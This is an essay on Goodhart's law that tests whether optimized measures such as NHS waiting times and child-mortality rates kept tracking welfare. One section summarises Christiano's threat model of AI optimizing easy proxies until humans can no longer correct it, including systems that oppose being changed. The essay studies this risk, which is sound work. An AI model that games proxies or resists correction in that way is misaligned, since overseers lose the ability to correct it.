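# Optimized measures that kept tracking human welfare, as counterexamples to Goodhart's law

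## Goodhart's law and the fear of slow AI failure

Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure becomes a poorer guide to what people care about once they try hard to improve the measure. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked at the Bank of England, and began as a remark he made about monetary policy in 1975. People have since applied it to exams, public services and scientific careers. Some AI safety researchers also use it to argue that AI could gradually harm whole societies by improving measures that no longer mean what they used to.

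Yet some measures seem to have kept tracking human welfare through years of optimization. Governments have worked to reduce child deaths, and airlines and regulators have worked to reduce accidents. More children do appear to survive, and flying does appear to be safer. People have interpreted Goodhart's law in several ways, and whether these cases are counterexamples depends on the interpretation.

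A classroom example shows the parts that all the versions share. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more. The teacher announces that part of the grade will depend on the number of questions each student asks, and students start asking questions that get in the way of learning. Learning is the *goal*, the good that people care about, and the number of questions is the *proxy*, a countable quantity that stands in for it. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly, and over how many options, people or machines select for a better value of the proxy. If questions make up two per cent of the grade, a few shy students may speak up, which could well do them good. If questions make up half of it, every student has a reason to look for the easiest way to produce them, and there are many ways to produce a question without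 learning anything.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but had no direct way to do it, so many adopted a target for a monetary aggregate, a measure of the money in an economy such as cash plus certain bank deposits. In an account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that each country tended to pick the aggregate whose past relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation, had looked most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart allowed that the oil shock and a property boom and bust would have done some damage anyway, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for whichever aggregate the central bank had chosen.

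Britain changed its approach to monetary management in 1971. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, Goodhart (1984) calls the experience that followed troublesome and at times unhappy. He later attributed much of the trouble to banks competing for deposits by paying market rates of interest, which the new policy had encouraged. The broad monetary aggregate that the Bank of England preferred grew very fast, while a narrower one stayed fairly well behaved.

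At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart said that any statistical pattern people have observed "will tend to collapse" when somebody puts pressure on it in order to control something. By his own account, this was a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The deeper analysis came from the Lucas critique in economics. People behave differently when the authorities change the rules, so a relationship estimated under the old rules may not hold under the new ones. Goodhart thought his own law was a little more general, because authorities who have set a target often want to show that they have met it and may ignore manipulation of the result when they notice it.

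The American social scientist Donald Campbell had reached a similar view slightly earlier. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Hungary in May 1974. Campbell held that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to damage the activity it was meant to monitor. These are separate claims, since an indicator can become distorted without the activity itself suffering. Both happened in Texarkana, one of Campbell's examples, where schools paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to items on that test until an outside evaluator found out. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He also named indicators that seemed relatively immune to distortion, including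 the US census and the cost-of-living index, and urged researchers to study the institutions that produced them.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, quotes this sentence in connection with examinations.

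Strathern's claim is much the strongest of the three. Taken literally, it covers every measure that becomes a target, so a single target that stayed a good measure would make it false. She may well have meant it as an aphorism, though, and aphorisms seldom state their exceptions. Goodhart wrote "will tend to", which leaves room for exceptions. He has not always kept the hedge when repeating the line, although it does appear in Goodhart (2006), on the European Central Bank. Campbell's claim is about degree, and part of it concerns the pressure to corrupt an indicator rather than the outcome. An indicator could hold up under heavy pressure, because it is difficult to fake or because somebody is watching, and Campbell would still be right about the pressure. Casting doubt on his claim would take a number of heavily used indicators that are no more corrupt than little-used ones.

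### Four ways for a proxy and its goal to separate

None of these wordings includes a mechanism, but *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four. It defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimization causes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy to collapse, and it notes that the variants often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the simplest. A proxy almost never matches its goal exactly, so anyone who selects for a high value of the proxy also selects for the error in it. Height goes with skill at basketball, but the few best players are unlikely to be the very tallest, as Manheim observes. The size of the effect is easy to work out in a standard case. Let V be the value of the goal and U the value of the proxy, with U = V + noise, where V and the noise are independent, both follow a normal distribution, and the noise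 averages zero. Then

E[V | U = u] = m + s(u − m)

The left side is the expected value of the goal when the proxy equals u. On the right, m is the mean of V, and s is the variance of V divided by the variance of U. This ratio is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the goal. It lies between 0 and 1 because the variance of U is the variance of V plus the variance of the noise.

Suppose that students' knowledge averages 60 marks with a variance of 100, and that luck in the exam adds noise with a variance of 25. Exam scores then have a variance of 125, and s is 100/125, or 0.8. A student who scores 85 has an expected knowledge of 60 + 0.8 × 25 = 80, so about five of the marks are luck. A student who scores 95 has an expected knowledge of 88, so about seven are luck. On a much worse exam, with a noise variance of 300, s falls to 0.25 and a student who scores 85 has an expected knowledge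 of 66.25.

The gap between score and knowledge widens as one picks higher scorers, but expected knowledge still rises by 0.8 of a mark for each extra mark scored. Under these assumptions, regressional Goodhart shrinks the gain but never turns it into a loss. With other distributions, the relation need not be a straight line. The formula also assumes that luck does not respond to pressure, so it does not cover a student who bribes the examiner.

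Manheim and Garrabrant hold that every inexact measure is subject to this effect. It may explain part of what Goodhart saw in 1975. Central banks picked the monetary aggregate with the steadiest record, and because a steady record is partly luck, that aggregate was likely to be less steady afterward even if no banker changed anything.

In *extremal* Goodhart, the relation between proxy and goal breaks down at values outside the range where people observed it. They may have fitted too simple a relationship, such as a straight line to a curve that looks straight over the cases they saw, or a different process may take over beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can withstand. Someone who has learned from ordinary days how much damage goes with each reading will underestimate the damage in storms,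 when the readings matter. In extremal Goodhart, the goal isn't guaranteed to keep improving with the proxy, even at a slower rate.

*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone acts on the proxy and the goal does not change, because the proxy did not cause it. In a hypothetical example from a Lancaster University teaching text, policy-makers restrict the sale of wedding rings to slow population growth. Couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying, so births continue much as before. Similarly, a teacher who raises everyone's marks with a pen does not change what the students know. Causal Goodhart can also occur when the original relationship was understood correctly. A planner may know exactly how windy a valley is, but build so many windmills there that the valley becomes less windy.

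In the remaining variant, *adversarial* Goodhart, agents with aims of their own exploit a proxy once they know that someone relies on it. The usual illustration is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras for the reward and left more of them than before. Manheim and Garrabrant call the history "supposed", but the story works as an illustration whether or not it happened. In the story, the breeders had no interest in cobras before the bounty. In other cases, the agents already have a different goal and act so that decisions based on the proxy serve it.

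### Christiano's argument

All four variants depend on how much effort goes into optimizing the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant consider Goodhart effects especially critical for AI because it offers so much more power to optimize. The best-known account of what that could do to a society is part one of *What failure looks like* (2019), a post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It describes a slow loss of control, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", and does not involve AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Part two concerns such systems and ends in sudden breakdown.

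Both parts describe what would happen if people failed to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. In the comments, Christiano said his median expectation was that people would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also conceded that the slow period might look quite brief to an onlooker, because he expected dangerous AI to arrive when everything else was already changing fast.

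The argument of part one has three premises:

1. Goals that are easy to measure are easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure.
2. Machine learning widens that difference.
3. The proxies that people build out of measurable goals come apart from what they care about, and correction eventually fails.

If all three hold, powerful optimization for easily measured goals ends up steering society, and human intentions about the future do not.

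Christiano supports the starting premise with the example of a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many forms of persuasion and keep whichever works. Someone who wants to help Bob find out whether he *should* vote for Alice can't rely on trial and error, because no result will soon show whether they helped. They have to understand what they are doing. The same difference exists between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, and between raising someone's reported satisfaction and helping them live a good life. Machine learning makes the difference larger because it can try a huge number of strategies and search enormous sets of possible actions, which helps most when each attempt quickly produces a score.

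Christiano's argument depends mostly on his claim that people will eventually be unable to correct the problems. He expects that for a while they will notice the problems, improve the proxies and forbid the worst abuses. But as the system grows more complex, the repairs become too hard for human reasoning, and people have to hand them over to trial and error, which again aims at something easy to measure. A police force might eventually reduce complaints by suppressing them, and the body that audits the police might also be working towards a score. Countries that slow the process down would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano later told Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP (2021), that people would eventually be unable to roll the changes back, because almost all of the "people" (his quotation marks) doing anything in the world would not want them to.

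Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, found the original post unclear on why this state of affairs should become permanent, and proposed five mechanisms. Three of them delay a remedy. Competition pushes each company or government to use the systems even when all would be better off holding back, people who profit from the systems lobby against limits, and for a time it is ambiguous whether things are going badly, since most of the numbers are going up. The other two could make the loss permanent, as society comes to depend on the systems and the systems themselves oppose attempts to change them. Other writers doubt more of the argument, mainly because of how people have handled earlier technologies.

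A well-behaved measure from the past is consistent with Christiano's starting premise that measurable goals have an advantage. A government may, for example, find child deaths easier to reduce than loneliness because it can count the deaths. A measure from before machine learning also can't show how far machine learning widens that advantage. But it does bear on both halves of the final premise. If people pursued a number hard for decades and the goal kept improving with it, then proxies do not automatically diverge from their goals, and it is worth finding out what kept this one accurate. If the number began to go wrong and somebody repaired it, then the correction worked. Christiano expects corrections to work for a while, though, so he can accept many past successes. They count against him only to the extent that whatever made them work would still be there once AI systems run most of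 the economy.

One genuine counterexample refutes the universal claim that every measure that becomes a target goes bad. It does not refute the weaker claim that such measures tend to go bad, just as one smoker who reaches ninety-five does not refute the claim that smoking tends to shorten lives. Counterexamples can still weaken a claimed tendency if there are enough of them and they were not chosen because they had ended well. Christiano's premise about correction is harder to test than either claim because it is about what happens eventually, and no finite run of good years can contradict that.

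## What a counterexample has to show

In 2001 the British government began rating each trust in the English National Health Service (NHS) from zero to three stars every year. A trust that missed a few key targets risked getting no stars, and its chief executive risked being fired. One target limited the share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department. That share fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004, which looks like a counterexample to Goodhart's law.

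Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, explain that when a trust reports that it has met its targets, ministers and the public can't tell which of four things has happened. The trust may be doing well at everything. It may be doing well at what the targets cover and badly at the rest. It may have met the targets in a way that defeats their purpose. Or it may have missed them and hidden this in the records.

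### Four tests

A definition of a genuine counterexample should rule out all the bad possibilities on that list. It should also exclude measures that nobody had a reason to distort. Four tests do this:

1. People gained or lost by the measure.
2. The measure improved.
3. An independent check shows that the goal improved with it.
4. Nobody sacrificed a comparable unmeasured good to improve it.

An independent check is a second measurement by someone who does not gain from the first. A loss is comparable if someone who cared about both goods might reasonably have refused the exchange.

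Goodhart's law is about measures under pressure, so a case without pressure fails the first test. Suppose a retired chemist measures the clarity of a lake every summer out of curiosity. Her readings improve, a university team confirms that the water is cleaner, and nothing else suffers. This isn't a counterexample, because nobody's pay or reputation depends on her readings. It is harder to judge how much pressure is enough.

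Suppose a factory pays its managers to reduce recorded injuries. The record stays at forty a year, while the local hospital treats fewer of the workers for serious injuries and the factory runs as well as before. The workers are safer, but the case fails the second test because the managers haven't changed the number of recorded injuries. We therefore don't know whether that number would still track safety if they did.

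Only the third test excludes cases in which the scores improve but welfare does not. For example, a city might fine restaurants for low hygiene scores but let them score themselves. Every score could then rise, without anything else getting worse, while as many diners fell ill as before.

The fourth test is for cases where the measured outcome really improves but something else gets worse. A school that earns a bonus for better reading might improve its pupils' reading, as confirmed by outside examiners, but find the time by giving up mathematics. Eye clinics in Bristol met a target for new outpatients, who were seen sooner, by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. Bevan and Hood cite an estimate that at least 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result.

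### Accuracy, improvement and cause

People often treat three questions about a target as one, though the answers can differ: whether the number stayed accurate, whether the goal improved, and whether the target caused the improvement.

A measure can become less informative about a goal while the goal keeps improving, even if nobody cheats. In the earlier exam example, expected knowledge rose by 0.8 of a mark for each extra mark scored. The correlation between score and knowledge is about 0.89 over all students, but only about 0.46 among those who score above 95. These top scores lie close together, so luck explains more of the differences between them. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves that if goal and error are both normally distributed, and the goal varies more than the error, this correlation falls towards zero as the cut-off rises, but the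 average value of the goal keeps rising. The paper calls this "benign" Goodhart. In its "weak" version the goal stays stuck below its maximum, and in its "strong" version the goal falls to its minimum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) had already separated over-optimization that is useless for the goal from over-optimization that harms it, and shown that the outcome depends on how often the error takes extreme values.

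Benign Goodhart is a failure if a good measure must be informative. It can still pass the four tests, because they require only that the goal improve with the measure, not close agreement between the two.

A measure can also stay accurate even if setting a target for it changed nothing. Suppose a county offers its head of roads a bonus for reducing road deaths. Over ten years, deaths fall from 50 a year to 35, and coroners' records match the county's count. Deaths also fall by 30% in the next county, which offers no bonus, because people in both counties have bought safer cars. The bonus therefore probably made no difference to the number of deaths.

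Measuring a target's effect requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. England and Wales both set a target for ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but only England tied star ratings to it. In Wales the rate stayed at about 50% from 2001 to 2004. In the year to March 2005, 14 of the 17 English trusts with comparable data reported beating the target. The ratings very likely changed the reported figures, but it is less certain how much sooner ambulances arrived, because Bevan and Hood also report evidence of gaming on this target.

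There is evidence that the four-hour target reduced deaths, which are much closer to what patients care about. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) estimate that it cut the time affected patients spent in the department by 21 minutes and their mortality by 14%. All English hospitals had the target, so the researchers had no untreated group for comparison and used the spike in departures at four hours to estimate how long patients would have stayed without a deadline. This assumes that the patients whom staff hurried through were otherwise like the rest, and patients' recorded characteristics were consistent with that. In their 2018 working paper, they measured the 14% reduction 30 days after the visit and found that it shrank to 3% after a year.

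Doctors also admitted more patients, apparently just to meet the deadline, so the target distorted their decisions but still seems to have saved lives. The comparison is with an imagined hospital that had no deadline, not with the years before the target, for which no systematic waiting data exist. The evidence therefore bears on whether the target helped, but it doesn't show whether emergency care improved over time, because care could have worsened for other reasons.

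### Gaming, displacement and ordinary error

*Gaming* is improving the proxy in ways that do not serve the goal. It does not require lying. When English general practices had to offer every patient an appointment within two working days, many refused to book any appointment further ahead. In one survey, 30% of patients said they could not book three or more working days in advance. *Displacement* occurs when unmeasured goods are lost because effort moved to the measured one, as in Bristol.

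Researchers define these terms differently. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, count both faked figures and displacement as gaming. Kelman and Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, separate the two and call displacement "effort substitution". The distinction is useful because detecting each one takes different evidence. A second measurement of waiting times for new patients could catch a clinic that faked its figures, but it would have missed the harm in Bristol.

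*Ordinary measurement error* does not depend on who benefits. A nurse may misread a clock or round a time to the nearest ten minutes even when there is no target. Auditors who made spot checks at 55 English trusts found reporting errors, but concluded that these did not undermine the overall national trends.

Timing can help distinguish error from gaming. In 2009 New Zealand set a target for 95% of patients to leave the emergency department within six hours. Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, looked at patients at four hospitals whose recorded stay was 360 to 369 minutes. If the times were accurate, about a tenth of these stays should have been exactly 360 minutes. Innocent rounding would raise that share, but it would have done so before the target too. The excess appeared after 2009 at three hospitals and earlier at the fourth,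 after its managers set their own six-hour target in 2008. Staff at all four described recording patients as gone while they were still in the department.

### The arithmetic of the gap

Comparing a proxy with an independent check at two dates can show how much of a reported gain is real. Suppose a ministry pays district officials according to the share of village wells they report as safe. An outside laboratory tests a random sample of wells before the scheme starts and again four years later.

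| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials' reports | 60% | 90% | +30 points |
| Laboratory tests | 55% | 70% | +15 points |
| Gap | 5 points | 20 points | +15 points |

The real share of the reported gain is the change in the check divided by the change in the proxy, here 15/30, or 50%. Equivalently, it is 1 minus the ratio of the change in the gap to the change in the proxy. The villagers gained safer water, but only half as much as reported.

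The change in the gap matters more here than its size, because a constant error doesn't affect the trend. If the laboratory had found 40% before and 70% after, the officials' figures would have been 20 points too high both times, but the whole gain would have been real. *Drift* means a growing gap, which might come from gaming or from something innocent, such as a change in how officials define a safe well.

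The check has errors too. If the laboratory tested 400 wells each time, its estimate of a 15-point gain has a margin of roughly plus or minus 7 points, so the real share could be anywhere from about 28% to 72%. When the reported gain is small, the share becomes almost meaningless, because it is one uncertain number divided by another that is close to zero.

Some or all of a real gain may also have causes other than the payments. If the share of safe wells rose by 12 points in a similar province that had no payments, and the two provinces would have improved equally without them, the payments account for only 3 of the 15 points.

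*New Zealand's emergency department target* (Tenbensel, Chalmers and colleagues, 2017) compares the stay that four hospitals reported with a total that includes time in short-stay units, where patients no longer counted towards the target. Across the hospitals, the median reported stay fell from 4.1 hours in 2009 to 3.7 in 2010 and 3.3 in 2012, while the median total went from 4.6 to 4.2 and then to 4.3. Both fell by 0.4 hours in the first year, so that gain was real. The reported stay then fell another 0.4 hours by 2012, but patients' total stay didn't get any shorter. Over the full three years, the total fell by 0.3 hours and the reported stay by 0.8, so about 38% of the reported gain was real.

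The total is an imperfect check because it relies on times recorded by the hospitals' own staff. It reflects transfers to a short-stay unit but can miss cases where staff stopped the clock early. It may also understate how well the hospitals did. Patients can receive good care in a short-stay unit, and the number of emergency patients rose by 9% between 2010 and 2012, so keeping the total steady may have been an achievement.

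### Hard cases

The third test applies even when the measure seems identical to the goal. If the goal is for fewer children to die, and the measure is the number of child deaths, officials can still only measure the deaths on record, and that number also falls when deaths go unregistered, which helps no one. The test becomes empty only when people redefine the goal to fit the measure, for instance by deciding that education is whatever raises test scores. Manheim describes managers who slip into this by forgetting that their measure was only a stand-in. To prevent it, one has to state the goal without mentioning the measure. That may be impossible where people want incompatible things, as they often do from schools, and then the third test has no single answer.

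The county with safer cars passes all four tests, provided that nothing else suffered. It refutes Strathern's wording taken literally, but it is weak evidence against the weaker claim that measures tend to get worse when they become targets. This is because the head of roads could collect the bonus by waiting and had little reason to tamper with the count. A case is more persuasive if people had to work for the improvement and could have faked it.

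Other measures keep tracking welfare only until people have nearly reached the target. Tenbensel and colleagues found that gaming became more common the closer a hospital came to having 95% of emergency patients stay no longer than six hours, although they had expected the worst-performing hospitals to game the most. Most of the real improvements in how patients moved through the hospitals came in the first eighteen months. After that, gaming was arguably easier than changing how the rest of the hospital worked, and new short-stay units gave staff somewhere to put patients who were about to exceed six hours. By 2012 one hospital recorded 24% of its emergency patients as staying less than fifteen minutes, largely because it counted people referred by their own doctors and sent straight to the short-stay unit. Counting them made the target easier to meet, because the 5% of patients who could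 exceed six hours now amounted to 6.6% of those who stayed longer than fifteen minutes.

The New Zealand target arguably passed the third test from 2009 to 2010 and failed it from 2010 to 2012, so a researcher who stopped looking in 2010 might have called it a counterexample. Any verdict therefore needs to state the period it covers. Cases in which people kept trying to improve the measure after the easy gains were gone deserve more weight.

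### Impossible or trivial?

One might object that nothing could pass the fourth test, because improving a measure always takes time or money from something else. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that makes this objection precise. In their model, resources are limited and the proxy omits some things that matter. Maximizing the proxy then drives everything omitted to the lowest possible level, since any resources still spent there could have raised the proxy instead.

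In Neth's example the only goods are happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*. Total value is *x* + *y*, neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The best possible world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Someone who maximizes happiness alone ends up with 4.25 of it and no beauty. Neth calls the shortfall from the best world, about 2.4, the ideal proxy loss. Whether total value fell during the optimization depends on the starting point, since 4.25 is a gain for a world that began with 2 of each good but a loss for one that began with 3 of each.

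The fourth test makes more sense if it compares the result with the situation before the target was set and ignores losses that are small relative to the gain. Hardly any real measure would pass a comparison with the best possible world. The theorem doesn't rule out passing the easier test, because it concerns the long run, and a health ministry that reduces waiting times usually stops well before closing every other service to do it.

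Whether a measure meets the definition depends on evidence, and the result can be surprising. New Zealand's reported waiting times kept improving after 2010, and only a second set of figures showed that patients' total stay had not. This answers the opposite objection, that the definition is trivial because it just picks out the measures that turned out well, though the definition does leave open why a measure held up.

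The objection is stronger against the word "comparable", since a sympathetic judge could dismiss almost any loss as too small to count. Naming the goods at risk before looking at the results helps. Kelman and Friedman came close to this when they used data from all 155 English hospital trusts to look for the harms that people had predicted from the four-hour target. They found that waiting fell dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of any of those harms, though this kind of search would miss a harm that nobody had thought of.

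## Counting the outcome itself: child mortality targets

One way to stop a measure from drifting away from its goal is to count the result that matters. Such a count is called an *outcome measure*, and child deaths are among the purest examples for which governments have set targets. Hospitals judged on waiting times could shorten them without making anyone healthier, but it is harder to see how a country could reduce the number of children who die without doing some good.

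In September 2000, 189 countries adopted the United Nations Millennium Declaration, which led to eight Millennium Development Goals. Goal 4 was to reduce under-five mortality by two-thirds between 1990 and 2015. The under-five mortality rate is the number of children per 1,000 live births who would die before age five at current death rates. A country that started at 120 had to reach 40, a fall of about 4.3% a year for 25 years.

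Lange and Klasen (2015) point out in *How the New International Goal for Child Mortality Is Unfair to Africa* that survival is an end in itself and a condition for anything else a child might come to value. Child mortality is also fairly easy to measure. *An Immeasurable Crisis?* argues that nobody can properly measure most of the Millennium goals, but it makes an exception for child mortality because parents remember the birth or death of a child and can report it accurately years later.

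Countries were under less pressure than English hospital managers, who could be fired for missing their targets. The pressure on countries came through reputation and money. The UN had extrapolated the target from global trends and meant it for the world as a whole, but Lange and Klasen note that governments, charities and UN agencies often judged individual countries by it. Annual aid for health nearly tripled, from $10.9 billion in 2000 to more than $30 billion in 2011, according to figures in *Seven Million Lives Saved* (McArthur 2014) from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle. A health minister could show donors good figures as a sign of progress, but could also use bad figures to argue for more aid, so the incentive to understate deaths was less clear than if countries had been paid a bonus for meeting the target.

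### From a mother's answers to a global rate

Rich countries register almost every birth and death, so their statisticians can count child deaths directly. Most of sub-Saharan Africa has no reliable register. *The Difficult Task of Evaluating MDG-4* (Garenne, 2015) lists islands such as Mauritius and Cape Verde among the few exceptions. Elsewhere in the region, the best evidence comes from household surveys, especially the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), a programme that began in 1984 and has run more than 400 surveys in over 90 countries.

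The estimate takes five steps:

1. Statisticians draw a random sample of households from the whole country, typically between 5,000 and 30,000.
2. Interviewers ask the women aged 15 to 49 in those households to list every child they have borne alive, with the date of birth and, if the child has died, the age at death.
3. Analysts use these birth histories to work out the chance of dying at each age during a recent period, usually the five years before the survey.
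4. They multiply the chances of surviving each age to get the chance of reaching five.
5. A UN group combines the result with other surveys, censuses and any registers, and fits a curve through them all.

Suppose 4% of babies die before their first birthday, and 1% of the surviving children die in each of the next four years. The share who reach five is 0.96 × 0.99⁴, or about 0.922, so the under-five mortality rate is 78 per 1,000. Because the calculation uses only recent deaths, the rate can be estimated without following this year's babies for five years.

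The last step is needed because surveys of the same country often disagree. UNICEF leads the UN Inter-agency Group for Child Mortality Estimation, whose other members are the World Health Organization (WHO), the World Bank and the UN Population Division. The group fits a flexible curve to all the data for a country and corrects for kinds of source that tend to come out too high or too low. UNICEF's *Looking ahead* identifies this method as a Bayesian B-spline bias-reduction model. The group then extends the curve from the latest data to the present, so if a country's last survey was six years ago, its newest figures are projections.

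No single body controls the whole process. National government agencies carry out the surveys (PRB, *2025 DHS Meeting Report*, 2025), and an American company, ICF, provides technical help. Until 2025 the US government paid for most of the programme. Researchers anywhere can download the household data and redo the calculation. The UN group consults each government about the estimate for its country but may publish a figure that differs from the official one. Outside academics advise the group on methods.

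This is not a fully independent check, because the government being judged employs the interviewers and the UN agencies had campaigned for the goal. But the mothers who report whether their children survived gain nothing from a better national figure. Each survey also asks about births going back many years, so it measures again the years that earlier surveys covered. To fake a decline, an official would have to alter thousands of birth histories and keep them consistent with surveys already published.

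### A large decline and a missed target

The world's under-five mortality rate fell by a little over half between 1990 and 2015, missing the target of two-thirds. Two regions met the target: East Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Medical Xpress (2015) reported that 62 countries also met it, including very poor ones such as Ethiopia, Nepal and Yemen. Sub-Saharan Africa did not, but its rate fell about two and a half times as fast after 2000 as in the 1990s (World Bank, 2015).

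Missing a target does not disqualify a measure as a counterexample, since the second test requires only that the measure improved. The child mortality rate halved, which is a very large improvement, and then kept falling. In the UN group's latest report, *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality*, Sharrow, Hug and colleagues (2026) estimate that the rate fell by about 60% from 1990 to 2024.

### Whether the goal caused it

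McArthur notes that progress towards the goals may not have been caused by them. Researchers can't observe the same years without Goal 4, so they have had to compare child mortality after 2000 with what they would have expected from the years before.

McArthur applied three tests to developing countries, from hardest to easiest: whether a country was on course to meet the target, whether its child mortality rate had fallen by at least 4.3% a year since the launch (even if it had started too late to meet the target), and whether its progress had sped up. Only 34% of the countries that were poor in 2000 were on course, but progress had sped up since 2001 in at least 80% of them and in about 90% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa. For decades the countries with the highest child mortality had made the slowest relative progress, but this pattern disappeared after 2000. McArthur estimated that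 at least 7.5 million more children survived between 2002 and 2013 than would have if the trend of 1996 to 2001 had continued.

He chose that baseline because progress was already speeding up in the late 1990s. This earlier acceleration is the main finding of *Causal Inference and the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)* (Friedman, 2013). Friedman looked for the year in which each indicator's trend changed. For under-five mortality, the change came in 2000 or earlier in all four versions of his analysis, too early for a declaration made in September 2000 to have caused it. This is weaker evidence against targets in general than against that declaration, since a UN summit had set ten-year goals for children's health in 1990. Friedman also acknowledges that the MDGs may have sustained an existing acceleration, or started one in sub-Saharan Africa that an average over all developing countries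 would hide. The World Bank mortality series he analysed also come from smoothed curves, which makes it hard to date a change to within a year or two.

Cha (2017), in *The impact of the worldwide Millennium Development Goals campaign*, projected each country's 1990s trend in child mortality forward. Egypt's rate had fallen from 86 to 44 in that decade, which implied a rate of about 21 by 2011, matching the actual figure of 21. Senegal's had only fallen from 136 to 130, which implied about 124, but the actual figure was 65. For sub-Saharan Africa as a whole, Cha calculated that the campaign brought progress forward by 4.37 years.

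The weak point is the assumption that Senegal's bad decade would otherwise have continued. Garenne names Senegal as a country where drug-resistant malaria raised child mortality in the 1990s, and he credits bed nets and new antimalarial drugs with large declines afterwards in countries with a lot of malaria. Some recovery was therefore likely once better drugs existed. But much of the money for nets and drugs came from institutions such as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which the growth in aid after 2000 helped to launch. How much credit the goal deserves for the recovery depends on one's view of whether donors would have paid without it.

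Using data on 132 developing countries since 1960, Lange and Klasen found that a country's speed of progress in one five-year period was a poor guide to its speed in the next, because of mean reversion: unusually fast or slow periods tended to be followed by more typical ones. Child mortality in sub-Saharan Africa fell by only about 1.2% a year in the 1990s, when the region suffered civil wars, shrinking aid and the spread of HIV, and by 4.1% a year in the 2000s. Some acceleration was likely after such a bad decade even without a target, so any study that uses the 1990s as its baseline will attribute part of the rebound to the target. McArthur's later baseline may reduce this error, but it doesn't remove it.

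The most negative verdict comes from the economist Declan French, who studied 129 developing countries. In *Did the Millennium Development Goals change trends in child mortality?*, a summary for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, he found no sign that access to clean water, sanitation or measles vaccination had improved any faster after the declaration. Public health spending and vaccination against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough had grown faster, but in his analysis economic growth, rather than these changes, accounted for the fall in child deaths. French (2016) calls that growth coincidental. However, none of the measures in his summary is specific to malaria or HIV, where the new aid money was most conspicuous.

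The goal probably did speed up progress in some of the poorest countries, but nobody has been able to separate its effect from those of economic growth and the recovery from a terrible decade. This affects how strong a counterexample the case is. If French is right, health ministers were in much the same position as the head of roads whose county bought safer cars. The figures were improving anyway, so they had little need to cheat. The accuracy of the figures does not depend on whether French is right.

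### Whether the number stayed true

Sampling error alone limits what one survey can show. Garenne calculates that an average survey in sub-Saharan Africa is based on about 1,120 deaths of children under five in the previous five years. It yields a rate of 128 per 1,000, give or take about 10%, so two surveys five years apart can't detect a 10% fall. *An Immeasurable Crisis?* similarly estimates that interviewing about 7,000 women every five years can reliably detect a 15% change. Surveys this precise can show that a rate has halved over 25 years, but not whether last year's policy worked.

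The choice of model matters more. Garenne compared four sets of estimates for 35 African countries between 1985 and 2010. His own used only DHS birth histories, and the others came from the UN Population Division, the UN inter-agency group and IHME.

| Estimates | Countries (of 35) where the rate fell by at least half | Nigeria | Rwanda | Lesotho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garenne, DHS data only | 15 | fell 36% | fell 65% | rose 54% |
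| UN Population Division | 8 | fell 38% | fell 52% | fell 25% |
| UN inter-agency group | 13 | fell 38% | fell 60% | rose 12% |
| IHME | 3 | rose 6% | fell 15% | fell 36% |

The four sources disagree on whether child mortality in Lesotho rose or fell. Rewards to individual governments based on one of these columns would have depended largely on the choice of model. The sources agree much better on the 35 countries together. Three of them show mortality falling from about 275 per 1,000 in 1960 to 96 in 2010, and IHME, which has a higher figure for 2010, also shows a large fall. By 2015 the global tallies were close. The GBD 2015 Child Mortality Collaborators, who work with IHME, counted 58 countries that had kept up the required pace, and the UN counted 62. These estimates don't independently confirm one another, though, because all the modellers draw on many of the same surveys.

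Garenne also describes a survey error that exaggerates progress. Interviewers do not question women over 49, so the births reported from ten or fifteen years earlier are mostly to women who were young at the time, whose babies die more often. This makes past mortality look too high and the decline too steep. The error would occur even without a target, and analysts can limit it by relying on the years just before each survey.

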